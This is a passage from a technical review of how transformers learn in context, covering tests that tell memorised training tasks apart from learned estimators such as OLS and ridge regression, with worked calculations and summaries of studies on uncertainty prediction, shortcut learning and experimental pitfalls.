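The same group had already found that this weakness can grow during training. In *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025), Rufolo, Piga and Forgione tried to improve predictions for the systems that a network handles worst. Standard training used 32 random systems per step, while the "robust" version drew 80 and used only the 32 with the highest loss. All training inputs were white noise, which has no regular pattern. The table gives the average error on new Wiener–Hammerstein systems with three types of input.

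| Training | Steps (millions) | White noise | Sums of sine waves | Random binary signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.7 | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.232 |
| Standard | 1.2 | 0.075 | 0.132 | 0.342 |
| Standard | 1.75 | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.365 |
| Robust | 0.7 | 0.070 | 0.130 | 0.223 |

Longer standard training improved predictions for white noise and sine waves but raised the error on binary signals by more than half. The researchers call this meta-overfitting and suggest that the network had begun to memorise training examples. But each training step used newly simulated systems, so the network more likely became increasingly specialised in white-noise inputs, because the training loss depended only on those.

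Compared with standard training for the same number of steps, robust training reduced the average error on white noise by about 20%, but the error on binary signals by only 4%. Its large advantage on binary signals over the longer standard runs therefore comes mostly from stopping earlier. The experiments did not include a longer robust run, which might have deteriorated in the same way.

On typical systems, transformers trained either way were less accurate than nonlinear least squares, a classical method. Given the correct structure of each system, nonlinear least squares had a median error of 0.023, about half that of the transformers. But its average error was much higher than theirs because the fitting procedure sometimes failed badly.

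### Estimating parameters of differential equations

Ahmed and Yang (2026, *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs*) trained transformers to estimate the parameters of differential equations from noisy measurements at random times. For example, one family of equations described a population that grows towards a limit, and its parameters included the growth rate and the limit. They tested the transformers on sample sizes that differed from those in training, but not on parameters outside the training range or families of equations absent from training.

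On a linear family, networks trained on 128 measurements became more accurate when given more, but the improvement eventually levelled off. Networks trained on more tasks levelled off at a lower error, so part of the remaining error came from limited training.

Ahmed and Yang also trained networks on only eight measurements and compared them with the exact posterior mean and with least squares. Up to about 16 measurements, the networks closely matched the posterior mean and were more accurate than least squares. With larger samples, least squares was more accurate. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, a network trained on eight observations would lose its advantage over the sample mean at 17. The two crossover points agree only roughly, because these equations have three unknown parameters and each sample size Ahmed and Yang tested was double the previous one. But the networks had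 neither position encodings nor a mask, so, like those of Teh and colleagues, they had no information about how many measurements they had received.

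## Which test results separate an algorithm from a fit to the training tasks?

Ahmed and Yang compared networks to both the posterior mean and least squares, and an experimenter can extend this comparison into a general test. As in the example of estimating a mean, the experimenter varies the sample size and the distance between the test task and the training tasks, and runs every candidate estimator on the same datasets as the network.

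### A grid of predictions

Take regression with eight weights, each drawn from a standard normal distribution in training, and noise with variance 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the n example inputs are spread evenly, so that XᵀX = nI. The excess error is the mean squared error on a new standard normal input, measured against the noise-free target. For OLS it is 8/n. The Bayes estimator under the training prior is ridge regression with λ = 1, which multiplies the OLS estimate by n/(n + 1), so its excess error is

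(‖w‖² + 8n) / (n + 1)².

The table compares these two estimators with a stored-task estimator for a list of 64 random vectors. The entries for the stored-task estimator are approximate. In the first six rows ‖w‖² is 8, its average in training.

| Test task | n | Stored list | Bayes (ridge) | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the training list | 8 | near 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| On the training list | 80 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
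| On the training list | 800 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| New, ordinary length | 8 | 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| New, ordinary length | 80 | 4 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| New, ordinary length | 800 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| New, ten times as long | 8 | 680 | 10.7 | 1.00 |
| New, ten times as long | 80 | 680 | 0.22 | 0.100 |
| New, ten times as long | 800 | 680 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

Testing on new tasks with a w of ordinary length is enough to show whether the network has memorized its training tasks, at any sample size. Ridge and OLS differ clearly only when w is long and there are few examples. With a long w and 800 examples, the two give almost the same results, so an experimenter could conclude that the network had learned OLS even if it had learned ridge.

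Errors alone are a blunt instrument. On ordinary tasks with 80 examples, the expected errors of ridge and OLS differ by about 0.0012, while the error of OLS on a single dataset varies with a standard deviation of about 0.05. It would take roughly 6,600 datasets to separate the two averages by two standard errors. Comparing outputs is far more efficient, because both estimators receive the same noise and most of it cancels. If f is the network's prediction, r that of ridge and o that of OLS, the number

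a = Σ (f − r)(o − r) / Σ (o − r)²

is 0 for a network that matches ridge and 1 for one that matches OLS. Errors unrelated to the difference between ridge and OLS average out. They still show up in the network's distance from both estimators, so it is worth reporting that distance too.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, can replace the squared difference when the output is a set of probabilities. Gibson and colleagues used it to compare each network with four reference predictors, two that memorise and two that generalise, on sequences from both listed and new chains.

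Noise is a useful third variable. When Wakayama and Suzuki raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 0.5, the ideal estimator took longer to rule out the wrong function families. More noise therefore keeps the prior relevant at larger sample sizes, which gives more opportunities to test whether the network uses it.

### The slope test

The rate at which the error falls gives a second kind of evidence. For a regular estimator of a fixed number of parameters, the excess error is about c/n for some constant c, so

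log(error) = log c − log n.

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −1. If the error also contains a floor b that more data cannot reduce, it is b + c/n, and the slope at sample size n is

−1 / (1 + bn/c).

With c = 8 and b = 0.01, the slope is −0.93 at 60 examples, −0.5 at 800 and −0.09 at 8,000. A single line fitted to all the points would hide this change, so it is better to calculate the slope between each pair of neighbouring sample sizes.

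If a Bayes estimator's prior pulls it away from the true vector, its curve starts out with a slope steeper than −1, because its squared bias falls as 1/n². For the long vectors in the table, ridge has a slope of −1.7 between 8 and 80 examples and −1.3 between 80 and 800, and it approaches −1 after that. OLS has a slope of −1 throughout. On new tasks, a stored-task estimator gives a flat line, and a network that always gives the prior the weight suited to its training sample size eventually does too.

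The test needs noisy examples because, without noise, OLS reaches zero error after eight examples, which leaves no slope to measure. The test should measure error against the noise-free target, because noise left in the target looks like a floor in the error. A slope of −1 is the wrong standard for smooth functions of unknown form, where even the best possible estimator improves more slowly.

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on sums of sine and cosine waves with an unknown number of frequencies between one and ten. They gave the transformers up to 50 examples in training and up to 100 in testing. The transformers' error kept falling with more examples, but the squared difference between their predictions and those of the exact Bayes estimator stopped shrinking after a few, showing signs of a floor that was not obvious from the error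 curve alone. For two standard methods that choose one number of frequencies, this difference seemed to go to zero.

In the same study, the transformers needed at most 10% more examples than the Bayes estimator to reach easy error targets, and about 45% more to reach the strictest. If the Bayes error after n examples is c/n and the transformer's error is higher by a constant b, the transformer needs 1/(1 − b/q) times as many examples to reach an error of q. Under this assumption, needing 45% more examples means that b is about 31% of the target error, and the transformer cannot reach a target below b with any number of examples.

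Joo and Klabjan argue that this inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. Their theorem shows that the number of extra examples must normally grow as the target gets stricter, but it assumes that the excess error stays above some positive constant. It leaves open whether larger networks or longer training would lower that constant. The inefficiency already appeared within the training length, so unfamiliar sample sizes cannot fully explain it.

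### Symmetry tests

Some tests can be run without knowing the true parameter, so they also work on real data. The experimenter changes a dataset in a way that has a known effect on each estimator, then checks whether the network's prediction changes accordingly.

Multiplying every example target by a constant c also multiplies the predictions of OLS and ridge by c, because both compute a fixed matrix times y. A stored-task estimator averages the vectors on its list, so its prediction cannot exceed the largest prediction given by any single vector on that list, however large c is.

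Naim and colleagues, whose transformers failed this test, summarised the results by dividing the average absolute prediction after scaling by c times the average before scaling. Comparing predictions one dataset at a time is stricter, because the average can scale correctly even when individual predictions do not.

A good first choice is c = −1, which reverses the sign of every target without changing its magnitude, so a failure can't be due to unfamiliar magnitudes. OLS passes this test, as does any Bayes estimator with a prior symmetric around zero. A stored-task estimator fails unless its list also contains the opposite vectors.

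To separate ridge from OLS, add a linear function a·xᵢ to each target. The new OLS estimate is

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(y + Xa) = ŵ_OLS + a,

so the prediction at x rises by exactly a·x, provided that there are enough examples to determine w. With ridge the estimate rises by

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀXa = a − λ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹a,

which falls short of a. For evenly spread inputs, ridge returns a fraction g = n/(n + λ) of the added function. The experimenter can measure g and solve for the penalty that the network appears to use:

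λ = n(1 − g)/g.

If g is 0.889 with 8 examples and 0.988 with 80, the implied penalty λ is 1 at both sizes, as it should be for the Bayes estimator. If g is still 0.889 with 80 examples, λ rises from 1 to 10, and the network is applying the same shrinkage whatever the sample size. For a network that behaves like OLS, λ would be near zero at both sizes.

The data can stay within the training range after the function is added. If a dataset comes from an ordinary vector w₁, setting a = w₂ − w₁ turns it into a dataset from another ordinary vector w₂, with the same inputs and noise. As a grows from zero, a stored-task estimator with plenty of data gives nearly the same estimate until another listed vector fits better, and then its estimate jumps.

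Reordering independent examples should change nothing under any of the three hypotheses. If the predictions do change, their variance across orders measures part of the network's error, because

average squared error over orders = squared error of the average prediction + variance over orders.

The test is informative only for networks that could respond to order. A transformer without position encodings or a mask passes automatically.

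| Change to the examples | Stored list | Ridge | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of every target | usually fails to reverse | reverses | reverses |
| Multiply every target by 10 | levels off | × 10 | × 10 |
| Add a·xᵢ to every target | switches tasks or stays put | rises by less than a·x | rises by a·x |
| Change the order | no change | no change | no change |

The ridge column assumes a Gaussian prior centred on zero. If the prior is centred elsewhere, the Bayes estimator shrinks its estimate towards that centre, so its predictions no longer scale in proportion to the targets.

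### A worked case: predicting uncertainty

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, ran an unusually wide set of tests on linear regression with eight inputs. Their transformers gave two numbers after each example, a prediction ŷ of the next target and an estimate σ̂ of its uncertainty. Training minimised

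log σ̂ + (y − ŷ)² / 2σ̂².

The best σ̂² under this loss is the remaining uncertainty about the function plus the expected noise variance. This second output, σ̂², makes the prior easier to detect, because with fewer than eight examples OLS fits the data perfectly and leaves no residuals to estimate the noise from. A good estimate that early has to come from training.

Each task consisted of a weight vector and a noise level σ, usually near 1. The weights came from a normal distribution centred on 1 with variance σ². The researchers drew two pools of tasks, one of 4,096 and one of 65,536, and trained a network on each, using 12.8 million sequences of 100 examples. On new tasks from the original distribution, both networks' predictions and uncertainty estimates were close to those of the exact Bayes estimator, and the network trained on the larger pool was closer.

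The task shift changed the typical noise level to about 0.5, 2 or 4. The exact Bayes estimator still used the training prior, but its estimates moved towards the correct value as examples accumulated. The transformers diverged from the Bayes estimator, especially when the shift was large and the pool of training tasks was small. At the highest noise level, the network trained on 4,096 tasks gave about the same uncertainty as for ordinary data. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that a network that matches the Bayes estimator on familiar tasks does not necessarily use Bayesian reasoning on unfamiliar ones.

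That conclusion holds for the full training prior, but the comparison leaves out the stored-task estimator. With this noise distribution, the highest noise level σ would be about 1.6 in the smaller pool and 1.8 in the larger one. An estimator that considered only the tasks in either pool could never estimate a noise level of 4. Even perfect training on the small pool would therefore produce the failure observed there.

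If the test weights follow the same rule as in training, the shift also raises their variance in proportion to σ², and at σ = 4 the typical target is about three times as large as usual. Some of the departure could therefore come from the transformers' known trouble with large targets. The Bayes benchmark also adjusts slowly to the new noise level, because the prior on the noise counts as much as about 40 examples. When the true σ is 4, the exact formula still gives an estimate of only about 3.6 after 100 examples, so a network that gave 3.6 would be following the prior correctly.

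To address the input shift, the researchers trained a network on sequences that each had their own variance for each input coordinate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. They tested it on inputs with variance 4, on two sets with very unequal variances and on randomly rotated inputs. In all four cases, it was closer to the Bayes estimator than a network trained on standard normal inputs was. This kind of training cannot correct the failure of a single layer of linear attention, so the benefit depends on the larger architecture.

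The length experiment separated the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their positions. Networks trained on at most 44 examples and tested on up to 100 stayed close to the Bayes uncertainty without position encodings, but did much worse with the usual ones. Other networks were trained on equally short sequences whose position numbers started at a random point, so their training included later positions but no longer datasets. They did much better than networks with the usual encodings. Networks trained only on 45 to 100 examples did poorly with fewer than 20, even without position encodings.

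### A shortcut that grows with training

The most revealing experiment in the same study trained the network on tasks where the sign of the weights determined the possible noise levels, although the two need not be related. Tasks with positive weights had noise levels between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.5 and 0.7, and tasks with negative weights had levels between 0.3 and 0.5 or between 0.7 and 0.9. The test swapped this pairing and counted how often the network placed the noise in the correct set of ranges after about 100 examples.

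Accuracy on the training pairing peaked after 20,000 steps and stayed at that level. Accuracy on the swapped pairing had reached 80% by then, but it fell steadily as training went on. In most of its mistakes, the network placed the noise where the sign of the weights would have indicated during training. At first the network estimated noise from the data, but it increasingly relied on the sign as a shortcut.

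Liu, Cai and colleagues describe the falling accuracy as growing confidence in the training prior, and an ideal network would follow that prior even more closely. Suppose the weights are positive and the true noise level is 0.4. The training prior excludes that combination, and the levels it allows that fit best are just above 0.5, so the Bayes estimator would give an answer a little over 0.5, which would count as wrong. Accuracy falls because the network is moving towards the Bayes estimator and away from a general one. Neither the final loss nor accuracy on familiar tasks would have revealed this, so the tests need to be run at several points during training.

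### What later work adds

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, extend the question from a mean and a variance to the whole distribution of the next target. They study Gaussian process regression, in which the prior covers functions whose values at similar inputs are correlated. Let G hold the correlations between the examples, k those between the examples and the new input, and v a list of n numbers. Both parts of the answer require the same calculation,

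kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹v,

with v = y for the mean and v = k for the amount by which the examples reduce the variance. Attention layers can run an iterative solver for both at once, and a small network can turn the results into probabilities for a series of intervals. The solver's error falls exponentially with the number of layers.

This construction suggests another reason why a network may fail on larger samples. The solver is stable only if its step size is below 2/(s + σ²), where s is the largest eigenvalue of G and can grow in proportion to n. If s = n and σ² = 1, a step of 0.03 is stable at n = 50, but at n = 200 it multiplies the error in one direction by about −5 in every layer. Normalising the attention weights prevents this, although it also removes information about the sample size and so can cause an error floor. In the experiments, networks without normalisation failed outside the range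 of training sample sizes, while those with it remained stable.

Even with normalisation, the solver's error grew with the test sample size, and deeper networks did better. A flattening slope can therefore mean that the network has too few layers to finish the calculation, not that it has the wrong prior. Comparing networks of different depths would help distinguish these two causes.

*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) tests how changes to the prior and the noise affect networks that produce posterior samples. The samples remained good in most cases, but in one scenario, lowering both the mean and the variance of a gamma prior clearly worsened every measure of quality, so a narrower test distribution isn't necessarily easier.

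### What can mislead

A network may fail a test because the numbers are too large for it, regardless of the rule it has learned. When Naim and colleagues tripled the inputs of their random nonlinear functions, the transformer's relative error rose from 0.23 to 0.77. The functions had no constant terms, so this also tripled the targets. Tests that reverse signs or move between two ordinary tasks avoid this problem.

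Researchers can include position encodings in an experiment without noticing, because a widely used software version of GPT-2 adds them automatically. Liu, Cai and colleagues point this out and suspect that the added encodings caused some of the sudden errors that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett saw on long contexts.

If the noise differs between training and testing, the conclusion can depend on which estimator the network is compared with. Suppose a network trained with noise variance 0.25 has learned the right ridge penalty for it, and the test data have noise variance 1. With eight evenly spread examples, the network multiplies the OLS estimate by 0.97, while ridge with the ideal penalty for the test data multiplies it by 0.89. The network would look more like OLS than like that ridge estimator, although it follows its training prior exactly.

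A single training run is also weak evidence near a threshold, where the random seed can decide the outcome. Goddard and colleagues repeated runs with new starting weights and new tasks and got consistent results. They also saw the training loss stay flat for many steps before falling, so a run that stops too early may show a failure that more training would have fixed.

Raw errors are hard to compare across tasks whose targets differ in size. In a test by Naim and colleagues, ridge regression with polynomial features had an error of 0.000022 on lines with coefficients up to 1 and 0.0023 on lines with coefficients up to 10. The error rose a hundredfold only because the targets were larger, and the relative error did not change. The transformer did fail on larger coefficients, but less severely than its raw error suggests. When the coefficient limit rose from 3 to 10, its relative error rose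 from 0.15 to 0.65, while its raw error rose 44-fold.

A test can look like a large shift from the training data and still stay within its span, as Garg and colleagues' test on ten-dimensional subspaces did. Hill and colleagues explain the success of an earlier out-of-distribution test by Garg's group in a similar way. They say the shift was between the examples and the new input within one context, instead of between training and testing.
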